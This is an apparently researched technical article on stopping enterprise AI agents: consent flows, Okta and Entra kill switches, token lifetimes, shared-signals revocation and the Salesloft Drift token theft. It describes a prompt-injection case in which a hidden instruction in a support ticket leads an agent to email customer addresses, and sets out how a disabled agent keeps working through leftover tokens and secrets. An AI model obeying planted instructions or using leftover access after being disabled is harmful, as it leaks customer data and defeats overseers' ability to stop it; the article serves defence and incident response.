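Removing the prompts will probably increase the number of working connections too. The MCP project complains that having to authorize each server keeps most of the available data and tools "switched off". Leaving some of them off was useful for security, because an employee who never connected the chat application couldn't expose it when hidden instructions in a document misled their agent. At the financial technology company Ramp, new employees now have their connectors ready on the first day, including any they might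 never have set up themselves. A company can keep some of the old protection by starting with one team, allowing only read access, and giving each connector only to the people who need it.

The case for central approval is weakest when the users are customers. Parecki and colleagues say that a business could use the same flow to connect its customers' accounts to outside services for analytics or fraud detection without a prompt for each one. But customers haven't agreed to an employer's policies, and the business can't claim their data as its own the way Acme can claim a project plan. If the business drops the consent page, it needs another way to get the customer's agreement.

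Some engineers want to keep the user involved. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), an individual proposal, combines ID-JAG with a step that asks for the user's explicit consent and stores cryptographic proof of what they agreed to. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) describes another draft, which names the agent on the consent screen and in the access token. This would tell Maria which agent she was approving and fill the gap ID-JAG leaves over the agent's identity. But if the chat company runs the consent page and issues the token, Acme's provider again has no part in the decision.

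Requiring both approvals would make sense for the most personal data. The company would decide which connections are possible, and the employee would decide whether to turn them on. The ID-JAG draft allows this because the receiving company can still apply its own policy, even though it doesn't have to ask the user. Claude's settings treat individual sign-in and managed authorization as alternatives, or use one as a fallback for the other. Until products combine the two, Acme can approve shared material such as project plans for everyone, withhold private messages, and tell employees what each agent can read before it connects.

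## Stopping an agent at the identity provider

An organization may have to end an agent's access within minutes. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in a support ticket, and the agent handling the ticket starts emailing customers' addresses to a stranger. A security analyst notices and disables the agent at the identity provider. The provider refuses the agent's next request for a token, but the agent may already hold tokens and passwords that still work.

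### The order of a shutdown

A complete shutdown takes five steps:

1. Refuse new tokens by disabling the agent's identity at the provider. If the team only cancels the agent's current token, the agent can sign in again with its workload credential and get another.
2. Revoke refresh tokens. An application's own authorization server may have given the agent one, and it can keep renewing the agent's access without asking the identity provider. If nobody revokes that token, the access could last for months.
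3. End live access tokens where possible. Applications that look up each token with the issuer will reject a canceled one, while those that check only the signature will accept it until it expires.
4. Change every secret the agent could read, including API keys and passwords in configuration files. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker who copied them, can use accounts that the provider doesn't manage.
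5. Stop the running process on the platform that hosts the agent. A process left running can still use public websites and any data it has already loaded. It can also keep trying to sign in, and will succeed as soon as somebody turns the identity back on.

If the hosting platform has its own administrator, that person can stop the process while the analyst works on the tokens. This is often the quickest way to halt an agent that has simply malfunctioned. Stopping the process isn't enough on its own, because many platforms automatically restart a program that stops, and an attacker may be using a stolen token from another machine. It can also erase the process's memory, which investigators may want to examine, so a team should pause the process instead if the platform allows that.

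A company can't always reach an agent's process to stop it. SecureAuth's *The new JML gap* describes an employee who installs an agent on a personal laptop and then leaves the company. The agent has stored a refresh token on the laptop and calls a business application directly, without going through the company's Okta account. The company can't delete the token from a laptop it doesn't manage, so somebody has to revoke it at the application that issued it. SecureAuth sells identity software, but the problem follows from how refresh tokens work.

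Changing secrets can be the most disruptive step, since other programs may also use them. A gateway that adds credentials to an agent's requests can make some of these changes unnecessary. Okta (2026) says administrators can cut off one agent at its Agent Gateway without changing credentials or interrupting other agents. This applies only to credentials that stayed in the gateway. If the agent also had a database password in its code, someone still has to change that password.

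The team also has to look for agents that received work from the one it stopped. If the support agent passed a task to the billing agent, disabling the support agent doesn't cancel any token the billing agent has under its own identity.

### How long the agent stays active

The time from an agent's first harmful action to its last is roughly

*T* = *D* + *C* + *N* + *R*

where *D* is the time until somebody or some software detects the problem, *C* is the time it takes to decide on a shutdown, *N* is the time until the provider refuses new tokens, and *R* is the remaining access time.

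If the agent gets access tokens directly from the provider, *R* is at most the lifetime of one token. With ID-JAG, where the provider signs a grant that the agent's application exchanges for another company's access token, *R* can be longer. Suppose the provider issues a five-minute grant at 14:00 and an administrator disables the agent a second later. The application can wait until just before 14:05 to present the grant, and the other company's server will still issue an access token. In the worst case,

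*R* = grant lifetime + access token lifetime

This limit assumes that the other company follows the draft standard's advice and doesn't issue a refresh token.

At 30 calls a minute, the token's lifetime makes an enormous difference:

| Grant lifetime | Access token lifetime | Longest remaining access time | Further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 10 minutes | 300 |
| 300 seconds | 86,400 seconds | 24 hours and 5 minutes | 43,350 |

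The 86,400-second token lifetime comes from a sample message in the ID-JAG draft and is not a recommended setting. Another sample grant by Parecki and colleagues lasts 1,000 seconds, which would raise the second total to 43,700. A company should ask each vendor for its actual token lifetime before using the formula.

Patel (2026), in *Okta Cross App Access (XAA / ID-JAG) in Nirmata AIControls*, gives a shorter limit, one token lifetime. Nirmata sells a gateway that handles the ID-JAG exchange for agents. The two limits are compatible because a gateway that exchanges each grant immediately adds almost none of the grant's lifetime to the token's. The longer limit matters if the client delays the exchange, or if an attacker steals both a grant and the credential needed to use it. Patel adds that an overnight job can't continue on a user's grant because there are no refresh tokens.

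Detecting a problem and deciding what to do often take longer than cutting off access at the provider. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to detect the stolen addresses and ten minutes to decide on a shutdown. With the five-minute grant and token, the agent can make up to 1,200 calls, 900 of them before anyone disables the agent. If the alert arrives at 11 p.m. and nobody reads it until 7 a.m., the total is about 15,000. Paying someone to watch the alerts overnight would reduce that total far more than shortening the tokens further, which would barely change it.

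Okta doesn't allow access tokens that last less than five minutes, even when a customer uses its own code to adjust them. At this rate, an agent can make 150 calls with one five-minute token. To stop an agent sooner, the application or a gateway has to check the agent's status on every request.

The number of calls is only a rough measure of harm, because an agent might use a single call to read one help article or to export the whole customer database.

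A company can measure the later terms with a drill. An engineer sets up a test agent that reads one dummy record every two seconds through each route in the inventory, then disables the agent and notes the last successful read on each route. The drill should run longer than the longest token lifetime, and the engineer should restart the agent partway through to check that it can't sign in again.

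### A test of Okta with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS has published a test of this kind, in which an agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore acted for signed-in users through Okta and ID-JAG. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a machine-written summary of the AWS article, describes the set-up. Before issuing a grant, Okta checks that the agent is active, that the user is assigned to it, and that an administrator has connected the agent to the target authorization server. The grant works once and expires after five minutes. AgentCore exchanges it for a five-minute access token that names both the user and the agent, without exposing the credentials to the agent's code.

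The testers then removed a user's assignment to the agent. Okta began refusing new requests after about one second (*N*), and the access tokens already issued expired in less than five minutes (*R*).

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a kill switch works, because the testers removed one user's access and left the agent itself enabled. If the agent worked for 500 employees, it could presumably have continued for the other 499. At each exchange, Okta also checks whether the agent is active, so disabling the agent should produce a similar refusal, but a customer would need to test that separately.

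The five-minute result also doesn't establish a five-minute maximum. If a user's last grant was still unused when the testers removed the assignment, someone could have exchanged it later, for up to ten minutes of total access. That is unlikely in normal operation because AgentCore exchanges the grant while handling the request. The summary omits the number of trials and whether the testers tried to delay an exchange.

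An agent cut off at the identity provider can still use its existing access token, so Le Fil IA's commentary overstates the effect when it claims that the agent gets nothing more after about a second.

The extra exchanges added about 0.6 seconds, or 2%, to a request that took roughly 30 seconds. For an agent this slow, performance is a weak reason to choose 24-hour tokens. The result also depends on AgentCore issuing five-minute tokens. Another vendor's server could issue 24-hour tokens in response to the same Okta grants.

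### What Okta's switch turns off

Okta promises more in its marketing than its support instructions describe. Its product page calls deactivation an "instant kill switch" that contains an agent "across every system", and Okta has also announced a Universal Logout for AI Agents that can instantly revoke all access tokens. An Okta support page describes a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

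Revoking a token has no effect at an application that checks only the signature. A company can test each application by revoking a test agent's token and immediately trying to use it again.

The authorization server is the most awkward of the three to disable, because other agents may depend on it. Okta's *Product Innovation* (2026) reports that since 6 October, one Okta authorization server can cover many MCP servers. That saves work during setup, but an administrator who disables the server to stop one agent could also stop every other agent that gets tokens there. Removing only the faulty agent's connection to the server may be enough, since Okta checks for that connection in the AgentCore set-up, but it is better to test this before an emergency.

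At Oktane, its September conference, Okta promoted a different approach. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) describes a gateway that monitors agents and decides in real time what they may do. Each time an agent calls a tool through the gateway, the gateway checks the agent, the user and the policy, then supplies a short-lived credential for that tool. Agent Gateway became generally available on 8 October.

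This lets Okta stop an agent that still has a valid token. On 2 December, Okta added a feature called Runtime Kill Switch (Releasebot, *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). When an administrator deactivates an agent linked to the gateway, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make five more during a ten-second delay, compared with 150 over the life of a five-minute token.

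Okta calls the feature generally available but has so far released it only to Preview organizations, which customers use to try features before they reach production. The feature covers only requests that pass through the gateway, so a separate API key for the billing system would still work.

Okta has a new log event that helps with testing. It records when the gateway denies a request because an administrator deactivated the agent after it received its access token. During a drill, the engineer should see this event on every gateway route. If the agent still gets data from a tool and the log has no denial for that tool, the agent is probably reaching it without going through the gateway.

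### Disabling agents in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent identity or a whole blueprint. Disabling a single identity suits a fault in one agent, but disabling the blueprint is better if an attacker may have the credential its agents share. Either way, the identity and its metadata stay in the directory for investigators.

For a wider emergency, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* provides three conditional access policies:

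- One blocks all agent identities from getting tokens.
- Another blocks all of the user accounts that belong to agents.
- The third stops employees from signing in to agents, which also blocks agents from acting on their behalf.

A company needs all three to stop an agent completely. If it uses only the first, an assistant could keep reading employees' mail on their behalf. The third can also be useful alone, since it stops agents from acting on employees' behalf but leaves overnight jobs and calls between agents running.

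Administrators who follow Microsoft's instructions create these policies in report-only mode, which is sensible during ordinary maintenance but blocks nothing in an emergency. A company should create and test the policies in advance, so that an administrator only has to switch them on. The policies require a paid Entra license. They don't stop anyone from creating new agents, but the new agents can't sign in.

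The hold also misses some agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry created some agents as ordinary applications, without agent identities, so an administrator has to find and disable them separately. Microsoft also warns that some of its own products, if they lose agent identities, may switch to standard application accounts, which lack the tracking and controls for agents. An agent could then keep working under an identity that the three policies don't cover. After turning on the hold, the team should look for recent sign-ins by ordinary applications as well as failed sign-ins by agents.

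Microsoft's guide explains how to prevent agents from getting new tokens, but it doesn't mention the ones they already have. Entra access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, long enough for up to 2,700 calls at 30 a minute.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft uses continuous access evaluation to end access sooner. Entra notifies participating applications of certain events, such as an administrator disabling an account. When the agent next presents its token, the application rejects the token and sends the agent back to Entra, which refuses to issue another. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, so an agent making 30 calls a minute could still make 450 calls.

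This works only if the application receives the notices and the program can handle the rejection. For people's accounts, it is supported mainly by Microsoft services such as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. Support for programs has been much narrower. In 2025, it covered a company's own applications when they called Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's data, and excluded managed identities.

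Agent identities are newer, so this support may not extend to them. An outside vendor's application also may not react, even though Exchange does. To check, an engineer can disable a test agent while it reads dummy data from each application and measure how long its reads keep succeeding. The engineer should repeat the test for an agent that acts as itself, one that acts for a person and one that has its own user account, because the result for one may not hold for the others.

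Because Entra can normally cancel these tokens early, it can issue them for about a day instead of about an hour. But if a cancellation notice never arrives, a 24-hour token allows up to 43,200 calls.

### Who may use the switch

Before July, an Okta customer might have given staff Super Admin, Okta's most powerful role, so they could manage agents. Okta has since introduced a narrower role that can create, update and delete agents and MCP servers. This makes it safer to give the night-shift analyst access to the switch. Okta's description of the role doesn't mention linked applications or authorization servers, though, so the analyst may be able to complete only the first of the three steps. A company should have the analyst run the drill from their own account, because an administrator with full rights wouldn't run into any missing permissions.

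In Entra, an Agent ID Administrator can disable any agent identity or blueprint, and a sponsor can disable the agents they are responsible for. The tenant-wide policies require a different role, Conditional Access Administrator. If nobody with that role is available during an incident, the Agent ID Administrator can still disable individual agents but can't use a tenant-wide policy to stop them all at once.

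It makes sense to let the analyst stop most agents without waiting for approval and explain afterward. If the analyst stops the morning summary agent by mistake, a team misses its summary, while waiting for a director's approval could allow thousands more harmful calls. A few agents need a different rule, such as one that checks payments for fraud. An attacker may want that agent turned off, and stopping it could either halt all payments or let them through unchecked. The company should decide in advance who can stop such an agent and what replaces it.

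Turning an agent back on can wait for a second person, since it is rarely as urgent as turning it off. The analyst also shouldn't need the ability to delete agents, because deleting a record in a hurry can destroy information that would help explain what happened.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

The kill switch Okta released in December starts when someone deactivates the agent. Policy violations and unusual behavior don't trigger it, according to Okta's support page. For a nearly real-time response, Okta tells customers to set up alerts in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many products, and to keep a written procedure for the person who receives the alerts. Okta plans to add automatic triggers.

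Some of the components needed to stop an agent automatically already exist. On 12 November, Okta (2026) began letting administrators set a single risk rule that ends sessions and revokes tokens, and also runs an automated workflow. It is unclear from the release notes whether these rules cover agents. In Entra, a conditional access rule can automatically block a high-risk agent, but only when the agent next requests a token.

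The identity provider's log may have too little detail for an automatic trigger. If tokens last an hour, it may contain one entry for every 1,800 calls the agent makes. An alert on "more than 20 customer records in a minute" needs a log of individual calls, which could come from a gateway or from the application itself. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* makes a sound argument for recording which agent used which data, and for whom, at each tool call, though Okta sells a gateway that does this.

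Automatic shutdowns can also stop mostly healthy agents, because real incidents are rare. Suppose a company has 500 agents, one of which goes seriously wrong every 100 days. Its detector catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy agents each day. Over 100 days, it stops an average of about 50 healthy agents and 0.9 faulty ones, so fewer than 2% of the shutdowns are justified.

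With these numbers, the shutdowns could still be worthwhile if a correct one prevents at least 56 times or so as much harm as a mistaken one causes. If a false alarm costs $200 in lost work, a correct shutdown has to save roughly $11,000. An agent that can issue refunds to 200,000 customers could easily lose that much in the ten minutes a person takes to decide. An agent that only summarizes internal messages probably couldn't, so alerting a person is enough.

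An automatic response can also remove only some of an agent's access. The company could immediately block refunds and outgoing mail but let the agent keep reading tickets while an analyst investigates. If the limits exist only as scopes in tokens, the agent keeps its old scopes until its current token expires, so this works best at a gateway or application that checks every call.

Fixed budgets are simpler still, because a limit of 50 refunds a day doesn't require anyone to judge whether the agent is behaving strangely. South proposed capping the number of operations, but sharing a count between servers adds overhead. If every call passes through one gateway, the gateway can keep the count. Patel lists budgets among the controls that Nirmata applies to agents' calls. A budget will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as refunds after a product recall, so an employee needs a quick way to raise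 it.

Attackers can also exploit automatic triggers. Someone who learns that a burst of failed lookups stops the support agent could shut it down at will by submitting tickets full of invalid order numbers. After two or three such incidents, staff might switch the trigger off, leaving the company less protected than before.

### Work left half done

Stopping an agent between two steps can leave inconsistent records. Suppose the support agent sends a $400 refund and loses access before marking the ticket as resolved. When somebody turns it back on, it finds an open ticket and may pay the customer again. Developers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so the payment application ignores a second request with the same number. The application has to enforce this because an agent that stopped unexpectedly may have no record of what it sent.

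Longer jobs are harder to repair. An agent stopped while setting up a new employee might have ordered a laptop and enrolled the person in benefits but not created their email account. A person then has to finish the job or undo it, which is much easier if the agent's platform records each completed step outside the agent's own memory.

If the fault is harmless, such as a badly formatted summary, the team can let the agent finish its current task and refuse the next one. The team shouldn't let the agent finish when it suspects an attack, because the agent may be carrying out the attack through its current task.

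Some actions continue after every token has expired. The agent may have scheduled an email for tomorrow, created a rule that forwards a mailbox to an outside address, or shared a folder through a public link. The applications carry these out themselves, so cutting off the agent does not stop them. The team has to find these actions in the applications' logs and reverse each one, starting with those that send data outside the company.

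The team also has to check the agent's queue before restarting the agent. In the case of the stolen addresses, the ticket with the hidden instruction may still be open. If it is, the agent would read it again with a new token.

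## Making other vendors honour the stop

Disabling an agent at Acme's identity provider changes only Acme's records. If Maria connected the wiki's agent to her chat messages through the chat company's consent page, the chat company renews that access from its own record of the grant, without checking with Acme's provider. The agent can keep reading her messages even after Acme disables it or Maria's whole account.

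Wes (2026) writes in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that an attacker may still be able to get in elsewhere after defenders disable an account, replace a signing key or cancel a token. To end an agent's access to a chat service, somebody has to notify the company that runs it, and that company has to act on the notice.

### Four ways to notify another company

The most direct method is a token revocation request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard usually known as RFC 7009, defines it. A program sends a token back to the authorization server that issued it, along with the program's own credential, and the server cancels the token. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens.

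The chat company's server accepts a revocation request only from the program to which it issued the token. It issued this token to the wiki, so it would reject a request from Acme's identity provider. The wiki's developers can have their software send a request whenever someone removes an agent, but Acme can't send one for them. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the request for cleaning up unneeded tokens, not as a defense against theft.

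The authorization server returns the same success code whether it has just canceled a token or doesn't recognize it, so a request with a mistyped token appears to have worked. If the chat application checks only signatures, the authorization server also needs a separate way to notify it of the cancellation, and RFC 7009 doesn't define one.

Acme can start an account deactivation itself. Many companies connect their identity provider to their applications through SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts. When an employee leaves, the provider sends each application a request to set the account's "active" field to false. *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* (Hunt, 2015) leaves the exact meaning of that field to the application, which typically suspends the account.

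Babu argues in *Your agent does not log in. SCIM does not know that* that many vendors only block new sign-ins and leave existing OAuth tokens alone. An agent that refreshes its token never signs in again, so it keeps its access. Other vendors record the change but wait for a nightly job to act on it, or cancel the tokens while their servers keep relying on cached token checks for tens of minutes. Babu works for SecureAuth, which sells an alternative, and gives no measurements, so it is hard to know how common each problem is. But the SCIM standard does not rule out any of them.

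An identity provider can also trigger a logout by sending a message from its server to the application's server. WorkOS's *Continuous access evaluation and B2B SaaS. Here's what to build* (2026) describes one version, OpenID Connect back-channel logout, as older and more widely supported than shared signals. It works well for a browser left open on a stolen laptop. But an agent with a refresh token may not depend on a browser session, in which case the logout won't affect it.

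Shared signals can cover more situations than a logout. Two companies agree on a stream of security messages from one, the transmitter, to the other, the receiver. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how they set up the stream and deliver the messages. One SSF profile, CAEP, defines events about sessions, credentials and devices. Another, RISC, covers events such as a disabled account or a stolen password.

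| Method | Who can start it | What it identifies | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token revocation request | The program that received the token | One token | Whether related tokens end too |
| SCIM deactivation | The customer's identity provider | One account | Whether existing tokens end, and when |
| Provider-triggered logout | The customer's identity provider | A person's session | Whether an agent's tokens end with it |
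| Shared signals | Any transmitter the vendor accepts | An account, session, device or combination | How to respond |

### A "session revoked" message from Acme to the chat company

Suppose Acme's security team ends Maria's session because something is misusing her access. Acme's provider then writes a "session revoked" message, which Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define along with the other CAEP events. Its main fields are:

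| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| "iss" | Acme's identity provider |
| "aud" | The chat company's receiver |
| "jti" | A unique number for this message |
| "iat" | When the provider wrote the message |
| "sub_id" | Whose session, or which session, has ended |
| "events" | The event type, here "session-revoked" |
| "event_timestamp" | When the session ended (optional) |
| "initiating_entity" | Whether an administrator, a user, a policy or a system caused it (optional) |
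| "reason_admin" | An explanation for the receiver's logs (optional) |

The provider signs the message and either pushes it to the chat company or holds it until the chat company checks for new messages. If the chat company checks every five minutes, that can add up to five minutes to the delay. In the specification's sample messages, the time of issue ("iat") is 168 seconds after the time of the event ("event_timestamp"). Those values are only illustrative, but an agent making 30 calls a minute could make 84 calls in that time.

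The chat company checks the signature against the provider's published key and confirms that the message is meant for its receiver. It then uses the "sub_id" field to find the account. This field can contain a session number, an email address or the provider's own identifier for Maria. It can also combine several details, such as Maria, her laptop and Acme's tenant, in which case the event applies to every session that matches all of them. If the chat company never stored the identifier that the provider uses, it won't find the account or end any sessions.

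If the chat company does find Maria's account, it decides how to respond. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale say receivers "can" use events to reduce access, and they define this event in terms of sessions, without mentioning OAuth tokens. The chat company might end Maria's browser session, cancel the refresh tokens of every program connected to her account, or only log the event. WorkOS points out that a receiver also needs a record of sessions that it can cancel on demand. An application that just waits for tokens to expire needs a redesign before it can act on the message.

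A receiver can request a test message to check that the stream delivers messages, but Acme still has to try an old token to see whether the chat company ended any access.

### Naming the agent without logging out the person

Acme would often prefer to stop the wiki's agent while letting Maria keep working. This is straightforward if the agent has its own account at the chat company, because the event can name that account. CAEP covers "human or robotic users", and RISC's event for a disabled account would also fit.

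An agent acting on Maria's behalf uses her account, so an event that names only Maria covers her browser and every agent working for her. To single out one agent, the event has to specify that agent's session using an identifier both companies share. CAEP allows this, but if the chat company granted the agent access directly, Acme's provider doesn't have the chat company's identifier for the session.

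The provider knows more if the agent connects through ID-JAG, because the provider then assigns each grant a unique number. The chat company could record which access tokens came from which grant, and cancel those tokens when an event contains the grant's number. The two companies would have to agree on this privately.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), the draft that sets minimum requirements for compatible products, requires support for only two ways of naming a user: an email address, or an issuer together with that issuer's identifier for the user. Two products can therefore meet the requirements without sharing a way to name one agent inside Maria's account.

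In an emergency, ending all of Maria's access is often acceptable. She can sign in again in a minute, and the provider can refuse any attempt by the agent to reconnect through it. The result is worse if the chat company treats the event as an ordinary browser logout, because Maria then has to sign in again while the agent continues with its refresh token. To check for this, an engineer can keep a test employee signed in while an agent works for the same account, send the event, and see which of them loses access.

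### Which products send signals and which act on them

SSF, CAEP and RISC became final standards on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. The interoperability profile is still a draft. The Foundation opened a public review on 27 July 2026 and planned to start voting in late September, but the working group decided on 15 September to revise the draft and restart the process, according to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new reviews will take 75 days before any vote, and the notice gives no start date.

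A product can conform to the draft and still ignore "session revoked" events, because it has to support only one of the three areas the draft covers: session revocation, credential changes and device compliance. Buyers should therefore ask which events a product acts on.

Some vendors have shipped support. Okta (2024) said in December 2024 that its transmitter and receiver were both available to customers. Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, sends signals about the state of those devices. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) describes a transmitter that reports risky users to Okta, where an administrator's rule can end their sessions and revoke their tokens. This helps Okta decide when to stop someone, but other applications still need to be notified of the stop.

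Redmond (2026) reported in September, in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*, that only the core Microsoft 365 services support Microsoft's own version, continuous access evaluation. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE* described how to cancel the live tokens of a service principal, which is Entra's account for a program. That brings faster revocation closer for agents, though a company should still test it with an agent identity.

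Other support is unfinished. Google Workspace's *Available in closed beta* (2025) announced, for selected customers on the Enterprise Plus plan, a receiver that ends a user's session when a signal arrives. WorkOS still listed it as a closed beta in July 2026. Keycloak added an experimental transmitter in May, and its receiver was incomplete. In April, Britive (2026), which sells controls for powerful accounts, announced shared-signals support that includes AI agents. Its press release is evidence of a product, but not of how many customers' applications respond to it.

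In October 2025, eight implementations took part in a compatibility test at a conference in California. Okta's product passed as both transmitter and receiver, while Jamf's and Omnissa's passed only as transmitters. The test showed that products from several vendors could exchange messages, but Acme needs its wiki, chat and billing vendors to receive them and cancel tokens. *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) concluded that "real-time security coordination is now a reality", which is too strong for a company trying to stop an agent. WorkOS tells software companies to expect to be among the first in their category if they build a receiver now.

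### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers took data from hundreds of companies using tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that connected the chatbot to each customer's other applications. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support tickets.

According to the notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. The tokens let them call Salesforce directly, without having to trick the chatbot.

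*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates the Salesforce thefts from at least 8 August to 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 9 August, they also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

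Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts often leave out "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for example, says attackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organizations.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the attack. The attackers entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August and spent several hours on the 14th studying how it was organized. On the 17th, they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. In the stolen text, Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens that customers had pasted into support requests, and it replaced them all.

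Several parties had to act to cut off Drift's access:

| Credential held by Drift | Who issued it | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, on 20 August |
| OAuth tokens for Google Workspace mail | Google | Google, which announced it on 28 August |
| API keys for other applications | Each application | Each customer, inside that application |

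Customers could also act on their own, but Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens and six days after the export. After it began its wider response on 25 August, Cloudflare disabled the Drift user in its Salesforce system and revoked the integration's credentials.

After revoking the Salesforce tokens, Salesloft at first asked administrators to reconnect Drift, which would give it new ones. Mandiant, Google's security company, later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Some of the new tokens may therefore have gone to a system the attackers could still reach. It is safer to keep an integration disconnected until investigators know how the attackers got in.

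### What the customers' identity providers could have done

A customer's identity provider couldn't cancel the Salesforce tokens, because Salesforce had issued them. Under RFC 7009, the party entitled to ask Salesforce to revoke them was Drift, the service the attackers had broken into. A company that used Google as its identity provider was better placed to cancel the stolen mail tokens, because Google had issued those.

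Stricter sign-in rules wouldn't have helped either, because the attackers never had to sign in. Okta acknowledges that controls at the identity provider "do not constrain any residual direct, non-federated access" to an application. Even when people sign in through Okta, it normally checks their network address only at that moment, according to an Okta support page. The session or token remains valid if the address changes later.

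Okta was also a Drift customer, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system. The attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). So a setting in the application protected this identity company. The same setting worked again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier connected to Salesforce.

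Address limits are one of the most useful defenses a customer can set up today, but many vendors don't offer them. CyberScoop reports that setting them for API calls is slow manual work that needs help from every vendor. The limits fail if an attacker sends requests from the supplier's own servers. Okta also recommends tying tokens to private keys with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, but attackers who had entered Drift's cloud systems might have found those keys there too.

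Before the attack, an identity provider could have shown a company that Drift was connected, so that someone could restrict or remove it. With ID-JAG, the provider could also have refused to renew Drift's access. Neither measure would have stopped the theft unless somebody had a reason to act.

Identity companies nevertheless use the incident to argue for coordinated revocation. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026), who works for Okta, blames a "missing protocol" for the lack of coordination between the affected companies. Okta likewise argues that shared signals and standard revocation would let companies cut off a token everywhere once they know it is stolen. Such a system would have spared customers some of the work of revoking API keys one application at a time, and might have warned Cloudflare sooner.

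But it would not have stopped the main theft, because nobody sent out a warning in time. Salesloft reported that it detected the problem only on the day it revoked the tokens, at least 12 days after the first thefts and three days after the attackers had finished with Cloudflare. Detection took up nearly all the time in the active-time formula. The best chance to catch the attackers at Cloudflare was in the four and a half days between their first login and the export, when they were using Drift's token from addresses that didn't belong to Drift.

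Cloudflare has since begun replacing its integrations' secrets every week. A weekly change at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between that first login and the export. Even then, the attackers could have stolen the new secret if they still had access to Drift.

### A broker that holds the tokens

Instead of asking each vendor to cancel an agent's tokens, a company can avoid giving the agent those tokens. Babu, in *The agentic identity broker pattern*, describes a broker, which is a gateway that keeps the credentials for every outside application. A request works like this:

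1. The agent gets a ticket from the company's identity provider that lasts a few minutes and covers one call.
2. It sends the ticket and the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks with the provider that the person is still active, and checks its own rules for what this agent may do.
4. If both checks succeed, the broker makes the call with its stored token and returns the result.

When an administrator disables the person or the agent, the broker refuses the next request. The outside application doesn't need to support shared signals or cancel anything. The broker can also block an agent from deleting while still allowing it to read. Okta's Agent Gateway uses a similar approach.

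Babu says revoking access takes milliseconds but doesn't report a test. The figure is plausible if the broker checks with the provider on every call. If it caches the provider's answers, the agent can keep using its access until the cache expires. A call that has already reached the application may also finish. For example, a bulk export could keep running after the stop, although the agent would need another request to collect the file.

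The broker controls only the requests that pass through it, so a developer can bypass it by pasting an API key into an agent. Acme can prevent some of these bypasses by adding the kind of address limits that protected Okta. If the billing application accepts API calls only from the broker's addresses, a key copied to a laptop won't work from the laptop.

Agents that run on a vendor's servers are harder to control. Drift held its own tokens and called Salesforce from its own systems, so a broker at Cloudflare would not have been part of that connection unless Salesloft had agreed to send its traffic through the broker. For vendor-run agents, Acme needs short-lived access that its provider can refuse to renew, or a vendor that responds to signals. A broker works better for agents that Acme runs itself, including those that use applications that support none of these standards.

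A broker is also another point of failure. If it goes down, every agent that relies on it loses access, including healthy ones in the middle of a job. Someone who breaks into it may be able to take the long-lived tokens for every application at once, much as the attackers did at Drift. Limiting the addresses those tokens can be used from makes them less useful elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an attacker who makes calls from inside the broker. A company should therefore give the broker's stored tokens narrow permissions, even though the broker also checks each request.

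### Timing the stop in every application

With so much depending on each vendor, Acme has to measure how long a stop takes in each application. An engineer can extend the two-second drill to all of them:

1. Give a harmless test agent access to one dummy record in each connected application, with the same kind of credential that real agents use there.
2. Start the agent reading every record once every two seconds, and keep a test employee signed in to the same applications.
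3. Disable the agent at the identity provider without changing anything in the applications.
4. Record the last successful read in each one, and note whether the employee lost access.
5. Continue until every token should have expired and any nightly jobs have run.

These invented results show what a company might find:

| Application (invented) | What ends the access | Last successful call after the stop | Calls made |
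|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Broker checks every call | 2 seconds | 1 |
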